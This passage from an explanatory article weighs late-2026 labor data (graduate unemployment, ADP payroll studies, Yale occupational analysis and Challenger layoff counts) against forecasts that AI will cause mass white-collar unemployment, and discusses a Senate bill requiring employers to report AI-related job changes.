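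A mediocre product can replace people as well. Suppose a firm pays a junior analyst $60,000 a year and software does the same work for $55,000. The job disappears, but the firm saves only $5,000, which does little to lower prices or create work elsewhere. If the software cost $5,000, the saving would be 11 times as large. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for inventions that replace workers but save little. If entry-level work is the "scut" work Enjeti says it is, this is a real danger for graduates, because software does not have to be brilliant to do it.

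None of this supports a forecast of unemployment on the scale Amodei described. In November, Enjeti had cited an estimate that AI investments need $650 billion of revenue a year. If all of it came from employers who replaced staff earning $65,000 and paid AI companies the same amount, those employers would have to cut ten million jobs. Ten million more unemployed people would bring the unemployment rate to almost exactly 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. AI that could do the work of so many people would therefore have a good chance of earning back its investors' money.

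In one case, Enjeti can predict both a crash and mass displacement without contradicting himself. If many companies sell equally good AI, as Exley expects, competition could push prices so low that investors lose their money while workers still lose their jobs. To make this argument, Enjeti would have to accept that AI is powerful.

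## What the employment data show

Young graduates in the United States find it harder to get hired than before the pandemic. AI is probably part of the reason, though no study has settled how large a part. The figures up to November 2026 show no sign of the mass unemployment that Amodei described.

### Graduates looking for work

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their rate was 3.6% in March 2019. It averaged 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 and rose to about 5.7% in the fourth. It was still 5.7% in early 2026, according to Quartz (2026). By the third quarter it had fallen to 5.2%, its lowest level in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026).

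The bank also counts graduates as underemployed if their job does not usually require a degree. The underemployed share was 42.5% at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020. It dipped to 41.5% in early 2026 but was back at 42.5% by the third quarter. Some graduates may therefore have left unemployment by settling for such jobs. These jobs can pay well, though, and the share has risen only slightly in three years, according to *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute.

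Graduates' difficulties also began before generative AI. For decades, new graduates had lower unemployment than the average worker. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, although the gap has since grown to the widest on record. According to HR Dive, Cleveland Fed researchers found that graduates' advantage over young people without a college education had been shrinking since 2008. AI may still have made these trends worse.

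If AI were reducing employment among recent graduates, the class of 2026 should have had an unusually bad summer. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tested this with the government's monthly household survey. It compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, with the same group in those months of the previous four years. Unemployment did not spike, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching, whom the official rate leaves out, raised the rate by nearly two points but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

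A test like this detects a sudden break better than a slow decline. Most of the comparison period came after ChatGPT's release, so if AI had reduced hiring a little every year, the baseline would already include part of that reduction.

### Payroll records

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study, uses ADP's data to follow a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how easily a language model could take over each task.

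Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, about 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if these jobs had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

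The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Axios's reporters had expected displacement to begin this way. The drop in hiring also explains why the damage appears first among the young. People leave the group when they turn 26, so it shrinks quickly if nobody replaces them.

How people use AI seems to matter too. The researchers drew on the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches requests to Claude with work tasks and separates automation, where AI does the task, from uses that help a person do it. The declines were mostly in occupations where automation dominated. Where AI mainly helped people, employment was flat or rising. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written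 procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice and mentoring. People pick up that practical knowledge by watching others work, which Enjeti had said is the main value of a first job.

The headline figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* has changed with each version, which makes the trend look steeper than it is. It was 13% in the first version and 16% in the November 2025 version, both from a statistical model that adjusted for other changes at each firm. The latest figure, 19%, is a plain comparison without that adjustment. On that simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in about a year.

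Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the plain comparison because it requires no modeling choices. They acknowledge that, since they improved their data, the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the model. This is a weakness because the adjustment was meant to rule out that firms with many exposed jobs were simply doing badly. The adjusted results still point in the same direction.

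The researchers list other reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so part of it may reflect problems facing graduates in general. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's records from other months.

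The comparison can also count one person twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and five would-be programmers become care workers instead. The totals are now 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, although exposed jobs have lost only 5% and nobody is out of work. The 19% therefore measures how far employment in the two kinds of job has diverged, and the share of young people AI has left jobless could be much smaller.

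### Other possible causes

Many recent graduates blame AI for their difficulties, but economists are less sure, as Gaines reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Interest rates are one alternative explanation, since expensive borrowing discourages hiring and rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers replied that higher rates affect employment as a whole but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than the rest. Their August data supported this, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms, many of which had overhired during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve has since started raising rates again, so the next few readings will be harder to interpret.

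Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the increase to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. That is about 0.4 percentage points, which leaves 0.2 for AI and all other causes. CBS News reported that Natalia Emanuel, an economist at the bank, wrote on its blog that managers find it hard to train beginners from a distance and may therefore avoid hiring them. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to jobs that people can do remotely.

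This is a strong rival explanation for the years it covers. But it does not easily explain the further widening in 2026, and the gap in the ADP data remains after controlling for remote work. The effects of remote work and AI are also hard to separate, because AI can often help with or take over jobs that people can do on a laptop at home. Exley used much the same test to identify the jobs he thinks AI will replace.

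EPI points to an economy in which employers are hiring few people and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone who does not yet have one. EPI found this in all industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and argued that AI is therefore not the cause. The information sector, which many regard as highly exposed, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the whole slump. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford finding, which concerns occupations rather than industries, because hospitals and factories also employ accountants and programmers. Tariffs may also have made employers more cautious, as Ball argued on Breaking Points.

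This kind of caution should affect young and old workers, and jobs exposed and unexposed to AI, more evenly than the payroll records show. That unevenness is the main reason to think AI has had some effect on entry-level hiring, but none of the studies reliably estimates how large the effect is.

### Occupations and pay

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for disruption in the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each kind of job. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should be shrinking as a share of the total. In an October 2025 article for Brookings, the researchers reported a largely stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reports that they still found no major disruption in June 2026 and compared AI's impact so far to that of the early internet. *U.S. labor market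 sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* (Traders Union) reports that people from highly exposed jobs were not spending longer unemployed either.

The comparison with the internet is only partly reassuring, since the internet went on to transform several industries. The method also groups workers of all ages together. If a bank stops hiring junior analysts but keeps its senior ones, the occupational mix barely changes, so the Yale and Stanford results can both be right.

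Studies disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, found fewer young people in work but little change in base pay. The wage effect in the Apollo paper was strongest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest, which is odd if the cause is a technology used mainly in offices. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises may look like an effect of AI.

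The absence of broad job losses fits what McCrory, Anthropic's economist, wrote in July. Neither he nor Amodei thought AI had displaced many workers so far, so they disagree mainly about the future. According to Fairlie and Wu, Altman said he had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for the first 11 months of 2025 and 2026. BenefitsPRO (2025) and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), report the firm's figures for job cuts that employers attributed to AI.

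| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% | |

Job cuts blamed on AI rose sharply while all other cuts halved, so AI's share of the total grew faster than the number of people involved. Much of the fall in other cuts came from the federal government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. Cuts blamed on AI still affected fewer than one in 1,000 employed Americans over 11 months, an average of about 13,000 people a month. The number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range by May 2030.

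The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026). They blamed it for about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings don't reflect changes in the technology's usefulness. A few large companies can determine a month's figure, and some of their plans extend over years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to shrink the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20–30% by 2030. Ohio, its home state, accounted for 15,790 of that month's 75,321 cuts. Many of the jobs counted under AI in November may therefore not be white-collar jobs.

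Challenger relies on the reasons employers give for layoffs, which leaves room for AI-washing. By blaming AI, a company can make layoffs caused by falling sales or past overhiring look like progress, and investors' enthusiasm for Block's layoffs gave other executives a reason to try. Marc Andreessen argued that until December 2025, AI was "not actually good enough" to do the jobs that companies were cutting, but he invests in AI companies and so has a reason to deny that AI puts people out of work. Some employers do not blame AI even when others suspect it. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly.

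Skeptics often point out that the wider labor data do not reflect these announcements, as in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That alone does not prove AI-washing, because 142,393 job losses would barely show in a labor force of 170.5 million even if AI had caused them all. A better test, which Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast recommend to employers, is whether the company can name the work that AI is changing. Layoff counts can also understate AI's effect because they leave out companies that quietly stop recruiting.

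### How near mass unemployment is

The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025. Rainey (*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026) attributes the fall to a labor force that shrank by about 178,000 in a month and by a million in a year. With fewer immigrants arriving, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low, so the rate can now be low even when hiring is very weak. AI is also creating some work for now. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

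*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar work has lost about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The article covers a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. The study put white-collar employment at 31.9 million, about 1.5 million lower than if its 2005–2019 growth had continued. According to the study, the missing workers "aren't being laid off" because nobody hired them in the first place. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for beginners was 3–8% below its recent average.

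The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace. The authors accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI explained all of it, the gap would be far below Amodei's range, which starts at 10.2 million additional unemployed people, equal to almost a third of all white-collar jobs by this count.

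A hiring freeze can do serious harm without moving the national unemployment rate much. Suppose four million people aged 22 to 25 would normally hold exposed jobs, and 19% of them miss out. Those 760,000 people would raise the rate by 0.4 percentage points if they all kept looking for work. If half took other jobs or went back to college, the increase would be only 0.2 points, which a shrinking labor force could easily offset. The unemployment rate is therefore good evidence against mass displacement today, but it does little to show that graduates are fine. It also gives little warning of layoffs, which could still follow a hiring freeze.

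### A bill to make employers report

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025 to get better information. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, because of AI. The department would publish the results.

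The most valuable part of the bill would be its count of unfilled vacancies, which neither the unemployment rate nor Challenger's reports include. But employers would still decide whether AI was the reason, and a company that boasts about AI to its investors might be more guarded with a regulator. The Senate sent the bill to its labor committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, Hawley and Warner will have to reintroduce it.
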